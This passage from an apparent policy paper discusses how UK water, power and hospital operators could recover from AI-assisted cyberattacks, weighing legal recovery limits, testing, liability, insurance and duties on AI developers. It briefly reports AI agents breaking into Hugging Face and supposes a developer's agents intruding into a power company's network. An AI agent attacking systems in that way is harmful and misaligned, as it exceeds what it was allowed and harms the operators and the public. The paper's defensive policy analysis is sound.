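| Any time, if pumps fail locally | Tankers and bottled water | Water company, with military help if needed | Shared |

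The last row cannot replace the others. For a region of two million people, 10 litres each is 20 million litres a day, or about 714 loads from 28,000-litre tankers. If the pumps failed for only 50,000 people, 18 loads a day would be enough. Tankers work well for a burst main or an attack on one treatment works, but a whole region needs working pumps.

The cost per customer need not be large for a service everybody uses. If a company with a million customers spent £60 million on generators that last 15 years, plus £1 million a year on upkeep, the average bill would rise by £5 a year. A flat charge takes a larger share of a poor household's income, so a government might prefer to fund part of the cost from taxes. The case for tax funding is stronger where the benefit goes well beyond the operator's customers, as with fuel reserves and spare transformers.

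Before any joint test, each operator could tell the coordinating body how long it can manage without each of the others and how soon it can restore its own service. Comparing the answers would reveal many contradictions. For example, a hospital might say it can last 24 hours without mains water. The water company might promise to restore supply within 24 hours if it has power by hour 12, while the power company promises nothing before hour 24. These plans cannot all work, and finding this out would take a few days of staff time.

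Tests could then concentrate on questions that paper exercises can't answer. Officials might disconnect one pumping station from the grid for a day, or have a hospital send its urgent blood tests to another laboratory for a weekend. They would time the switch to the backup and check whether staff could cope. Hospitals need especially careful tests, since a rehearsal that delays treatment can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. They could start by testing in quiet periods, with the normal system ready to take over.

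Some capabilities make sense only if the state owns them, including spare transformers, fuel reserves, communications that do not depend on public networks, and a team that can help several victims at once. The UK has begun to build something like such a team. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister announced plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026). Officials had also used leading AI models to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 government departments. The government could offer the same service to small water companies and hospitals that cannot afford their own specialists.

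### Three ways to design it

A government could write the limits into law, leave each sector to issue guidance, or run demanding tests without setting any limit. To compare these options, suppose a water company needs 60 hours to restore supply after losing its control systems, but the public can manage without water for only 24 hours.

| Design | Closest existing example | What happens to the 60-hour company | Main weakness |
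|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | Britain's electricity restart standard | It must reach 24 hours by a fixed date | Ministers may choose a limit that is loose enough for everyone to pass |
| Guidance by sector | CI Fortify | It can set itself a 72-hour target and meet it | The operator decides how much harm is acceptable |
| Testing without limits | The Bank of England's cyber stress tests | Everyone learns about the 60 hours, but it need not shorten them | Repeated tests may find the same gap |

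The restart standard is good evidence that a legal limit can work outside finance. The government announced it in 2021 and gave the system operator until the end of 2026 to comply, a longer transition than banks had. The grid was an easy case in some respects, because one organisation coordinates all of it and can pay generators to be ready. Britain's water sector and hospitals' suppliers have no equivalent coordinator.

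Guidance is quicker to change than binding rules, which matters because attackers improve every few months. It also suits recovery methods, since isolating a pumping station is different from isolating a laboratory. But it is a poor way to limit how long an outage may last. A company that may choose its own limit has the same financial incentive as a bank to choose a long one, and its customers cannot move to a competitor.

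Testing without limits would be the most honest way to start in health, where nobody has good data on recovery times. But if the rules never added limits, a hospital trust could fail in the same way every year and still meet all its duties.

The best arrangement is probably a legal limit for a few outcomes, with guidance on how to achieve them. The authorities could publish the limits at the start, spend two or three years testing and funding repairs, and only then begin enforcement. Electricity could go first, with the restart standard toughened to cover damaged equipment. In health, the duty to meet the limit should fall on the national or regional body that controls the money, so that an underfunded hospital is not liable for a decision made elsewhere.

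### Controls, liability and insurance

Minimum security controls are the main alternative, and most existing laws rely on them. They are cheaper than duplicate equipment and prevent the harm altogether when they work. Good security practice would have stopped nearly every AI-assisted attack that the NCSC had seen by this autumn.

Security controls let more attacks through when attackers make more attempts. Suppose controls cut an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 0.5% per attempt. At ten attempts a year, an operator goes from one break-in a year to one every 20 years. If cheap AI raises the number of attempts to 1,000, the same controls let through five a year. An operator without them would suffer 100, so the controls are still worth having, but the operator now also needs to recover quickly. Operators fund both from the same budget, and an inspector can check a list of controls much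 more easily than an operator's ability to rebuild its systems.

Liability would make operators or their suppliers pay for the harm they cause. It would encourage a pathology company to protect hospitals that currently bear most of the cost of its failures. Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the company owns, since a small supplier can go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. Fear of lawsuits may also make operators hide what went wrong. CIRCIA deals with this by barring the government from using an operator's report as evidence in enforcement, although Poireault notes that the protection does not cover the incident itself.

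Insurers can spread the cost of isolated attacks and require backups before selling a policy. They cannot easily cover an AI attack that hits hundreds of customers on the same day, because all of them would claim at once. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standard cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Society most needs a recovery limit for these attacks, so the government would end up insuring them anyway. Insurance also pays for losses after an attack but does not restore services such as water.

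### Where AI developers stand

All these measures regulate the organisations that might suffer an attack, and none requires the companies that build the AI systems to limit the disruption their models cause. If resilience rules had covered Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into it, they would have tested Hugging Face's recovery and required nothing of OpenAI.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what UK law lacks, including statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting by developers, a power to stop dangerous systems, and rules on liability and redress. The AI Security Institute tests new models before release, but it has relied on developers' cooperation. Narayan told Parliament that officials had been working with the companies and the US government to keep the Institute's access to models.

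Ministers have started to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to close part of the gap. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, leaving the detail to later legislation. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were also considering a power to limit the use of AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

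Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The concern is fair, because ministers would write the limits of the power later. The power might also lead a foreign company to withdraw its models from Britain, including from the hospitals and water companies that use them for defence. The government could reduce both risks by putting the purpose and limits of the power in the Bill itself.

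A backbench proposal went further. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, sets out a new clause that would let ministers acquire last-resort powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Tolerances would show ministers how long each shutdown could safely last.

In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that the president should designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with security baselines and a lead agency. Its main reason is that other sectors build on a handful of models, so a flaw in one can spread widely. Designation would help protect those models from sabotage and theft, but it would treat developers mostly as potential victims. A developer could meet every security baseline while its own agents attacked somebody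 else.

A few duties on developers would directly shorten outages. A developer that discovers its agents inside a power company's network could have to warn the company within an hour, stop the agents and hand over the logs. Engineers would then know when the intrusion began, which the retail bank did not know when it spent hours looking for a clean backup. Developers could also guarantee infrastructure operators access to their strongest models during an emergency. None of this would work against an attacker running an open-weight model. Developer duties can reduce the number of attacks and speed up some recoveries, but operators must still be able to recover without developers' help.

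### Whether spending can keep up

Some critics will argue that the effort is hopeless. Attackers' abilities are doubling in months, while a water company plans its spending years ahead and may take three years to install a backup. If each improvement in AI requires more spending, operators will always be behind, and the money might do more good preventing dangerous AI.

The argument is strongest against spending on detection and defence, where the operator has to keep up with the attacker's improving abilities. Recovery only has to match the damage, which is limited here, as it is for a bank's computers, because even an attacker with better AI can disable only the substations and pumps that exist. An operator that can run every pump by hand, and has enough crews to do so, is ready for any attacker who only switches pumps off. Some protections involve no software, so an intruder cannot reprogram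 a mechanical relief valve or remotely empty a water tower that has a manual outlet.

Resilience spending is also useful when there is no attack. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI accidents may become a normal feature of life, and that countries that absorb them well could then gain more from AI over time than countries that developed it first. The same generators and crews are useful after storms and failed software updates, so an operator does not need to know the odds of an AI attack to justify paying for them.

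A reserve of spare equipment eventually runs out if an attacker can destroy equipment faster than factories can replace it. Suppose a country holds 20 spare transformers, receives one new one a month and loses five a month to attacks. Its reserve falls by four a month and is gone after five months. Doubling the reserve to 40 would add another five months, at great expense. A better defence would be to make remote destruction impossible by fitting each transformer with a protective switch that has no network connection and cuts the power before damage occurs.
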